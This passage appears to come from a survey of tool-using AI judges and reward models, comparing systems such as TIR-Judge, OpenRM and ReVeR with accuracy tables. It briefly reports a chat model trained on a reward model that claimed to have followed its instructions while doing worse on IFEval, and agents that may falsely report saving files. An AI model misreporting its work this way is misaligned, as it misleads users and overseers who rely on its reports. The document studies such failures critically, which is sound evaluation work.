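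It did much worse when it had to score one answer at a time. With Python, its accuracy on IFEval fell from 57.4% to 34.0%. Ties earn half a point in this setting, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%. After training, the two 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge scored 77.8% and 83.0% on the same test.

Gemini gained 3.2 points on PPE Correctness, more than half of it from IFEval. On RewardBench it lost 3.3 points. The loss extended beyond chat to the reasoning items, where accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.8%. A higher cap on tool calls might recover some of the loss, since Gemini sometimes used all its calls before reaching a verdict.

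The benefit of tools also depends on the model's ability among newer models. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on records of agents' long computer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged better when it could inspect the material through Codex CLI, a program that lets it run commands, than when it received everything in one prompt. The open model Qwen 3.6 27B judged better with a single prompt than with a similar program.

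Tools should help most when the text doesn't contain the evidence. An agent may report that it saved a presentation, but a judge has to check the file to know whether it did. *AJ-Bench* (2026) let judges use tools to investigate such cases in search, file-system and presentation tasks. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged most of these tasks better with tools, without special training.

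Ordinary preference tests contain few such cases. When the answers contain nearly all the evidence, a judge with tools has little to find. You et al. gathered scores on three common benchmarks for five judges that carry out their own checks, and found uneven gains. They call for tests that measure how reliably a judge finds missing evidence.

### Search for long answers

Long answers about science or medicine contain many claims, and a small model can't store all the facts needed to check them. *OpenReward* trains a judge to look those facts up. The judge, OpenRM (also called OpenReward in the revised version of the paper), searches Wikipedia, arXiv papers or medical abstracts and then picks the better of two answers. It was trained by reinforcement learning on about 27,000 pairs of answers.

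The paper also includes a text-only control, RM-R1, a judge based on the same Qwen-2.5-7B model that was trained further on the same pairs but couldn't search. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 Wikipedia, 500 scientific and 1,000 medical pairs made the same way as the training data.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, no further training | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
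| RM-R1, trained on the pairs | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenRM, 7B, with search | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with search | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.0 |

The judge with the tool beats the trained text-only judge by 23 points, the largest gain from a tool in any comparison with matching training data. How much of that gain reflects better judgment depends on how the pairs were created.

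For each pair of answers, a language model read a document and wrote a question about it. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document got the label "better". OpenRM searches collections of the same kind, so it may find the document used to write the better-labeled answer. It can then pick the answer that resembles the document without checking whether the other one is wrong.

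In one sample pair, for example, the question is about classifying French literary texts by genre. One answer mentions the DEFT 2014 challenge, a detail that probably comes from the source paper. The other opens by stating that the provided information does not discuss the subject, then answers from general knowledge. A search that returns the paper would support the first answer, but a judge could also pick it without searching, because of the second answer's opening sentence. Most pairs can't contain such giveaways, or the trained text-only judge would have scored well above 68%.

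The medical results raise doubts about the labels. On 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with only 33% of the labels and Gemini-2.5-Pro with 36%. Guessing would give about 50%, so both models usually preferred the answers labeled worse. Those answers may have been fluent but false, with errors that a judge needs search to detect. Or a capable model, writing from memory, may often have produced answers just as good as the ones labeled better, which were based on a single document and may have stuck too closely to it. Search barely changed DeepSeek's verdicts, which fits the second explanation, since search would have few errors to expose in the rejected answers. But it improved GPT-4o's agreement with the labels by 9 points, which fits the first explanation better.

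Two changes to the experiment would help settle this. The researchers could remove the source documents from the search index but leave other documents on the same subject. A judge that really checks facts should then lose little accuracy. Experts could also compare a sample of the medical answers without knowing which one was based on the source document.

The gains are smaller on data from other sources. On PandaLM and RewardBench, two general tests of judges, OpenRM averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for the text-only RRM-7B, which was trained on about 15 times as much data. *OpenReward* reports 68.3% on RewardBench for RM-R1, another text-only judge, but Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same model. Their figure would put RM-R1 ahead of OpenRM, which scored 77.7% on that test.

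Even when OpenRM searches and reaches the right verdict, the search may not be the reason. In one example, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. RM-R1 picks a numbered list of influences because of its structure. OpenRM describes the other answer as more detailed, then searches Wikipedia and finds material on Slavic influences. It picks that answer for its detail, which it had described before the search.

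*OpenReward* also varied the reward. In the standard version, a correct verdict earns a point, and choosing an appropriate tool adds half a point, but only if the verdict is correct. Without this bonus, the judge mostly stopped searching and its accuracy dropped. When it could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much. In this comparison, the judge averaged 86.9% with the standard reward and 89.6% with a larger bonus, so the headline figure of 91.3% may be a few points higher than a repeat run would give.

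The paper argues that imitation would limit a judge to fixed traces, but it doesn't compare OpenRM with a judge trained by imitation. Its results therefore support using search as a tool, but they don't show whether a model would learn to use it from example traces.

The benefit for chat models was modest. The researchers used each judge to choose better and worse answers from an existing dataset, then trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the choices. The model's average score on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness was 45.9% before this training, 47.1% after training on RM-R1's choices and 48.0% after training on OpenRM's.

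### Imitation alone, with rules checked by code

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, the most recent system in this line, which learns to judge only from example traces. It uses two 4-billion-parameter models. One reads the prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The other, the judge, checks one answer at a time against the rubric and can run Python to do so.

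Each criterion is either a hard rule, which an answer passes or fails, or a principle, which it satisfies to a degree from 0 to 100. The final score is

S = (number of hard rules passed) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles).

The second term is always below 1, so satisfying one more hard rule outweighs any difference in quality. Suppose the rubric for the eucalyptus poem has two hard rules, that the answer be in verse and have at least 350 words, and one principle, vivid language. A 321-word poem with 95 for vividness scores 1 + 95/101, or 1.94. A 360-word poem with 20 for vividness scores 2 + 20/101, or 2.20, and wins. A single count can decide the verdict, so a judge that miscounts when it relies on reading would often pick the wrong answer.

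The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the rubrics and judgments without seeing the preference label or the competing answer. Liu and Wang kept a pair only if the teacher scored the better answer higher, which left 30,310 of 41,388 pairs (73%). In most of the rejected pairs, the teacher scored the worse answer higher, and about a fifth were ties. The judge trained on two traces per pair, one for each answer. About 59% of these traces include running a program, so unlike TARA's traces, they also contain many examples of judging without a tool.

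ReVeR was more accurate on average than rubric-based judges with 8 billion parameters that compare two answers by reading alone. Its advantage was clearest in instruction following, where it beat them on every test. This agrees with TIR-Judge's results, and ReVeR learned only by imitation. But ReVeR also uses different rubrics and scores each answer separately, so its advantage can't be attributed entirely to the tool.

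The comparison also includes some very weak text-only judges. On RewardBench 2's instruction-following items, two 7-billion-parameter judges chose correctly only about 10% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The best 32-billion-parameter judge reached 37%.

A more accurate reward model didn't always produce a better chat model. Liu and Wang used several reward models for reinforcement learning. Of those that compare two answers, the most accurate produced a chat model that claimed to have followed its instructions but did worse on IFEval than before training. A reward model that only reads the answer can accept such a claim, but the claim doesn't affect a program that counts the words.

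### Gains by type of task

Gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy. The rows on mathematical steps and tables come from the experiments with GenPRM and its adaptation to tables.

| Type of task | Tool | Gain | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions, such as length and letter counts | Python | Higher than a text-only judge with the same training data; 17 to 21 points above much larger text-only judges on IFEval | Strong for the tool (Xu and colleagues); moderate for imitation alone (Liu and Wang) |
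| Steps that read or add up table data | Python | About 10 over written analysis | Fairly strong, from hand-labeled steps |
| Steps in competition mathematics | Python | 0.6 from running code after written analysis | Weak; could be chance |
| Short programs | Tests run in Python | 11 over a plain model | Weak; the same tests define the wrong answers |
| Dates and weather | Calendar and weather service | 16 to 18 over a plain model | Weak; the tools supplied the labels |
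| Foreign-language answers | Translator | 57 over a plain model | Weak; the plain model did worse than guessing |
| Short factual questions | Wikipedia search | 0.7 over a plain model | Weak; little room to improve |
| Long answers to everyday questions | Google Search | −7.5 on 134 pairs, +2.9 on 2,400 | Moderate for a small gain (Li and colleagues) |
| Long scientific and medical answers | Search of papers and Wikipedia | 23 over a text-only judge with the same training data | Moderate; the search may find the document behind the label (*OpenReward*) |
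| Chat and safety | Python | Slightly negative | Moderate; one controlled comparison (Xu and colleagues) |
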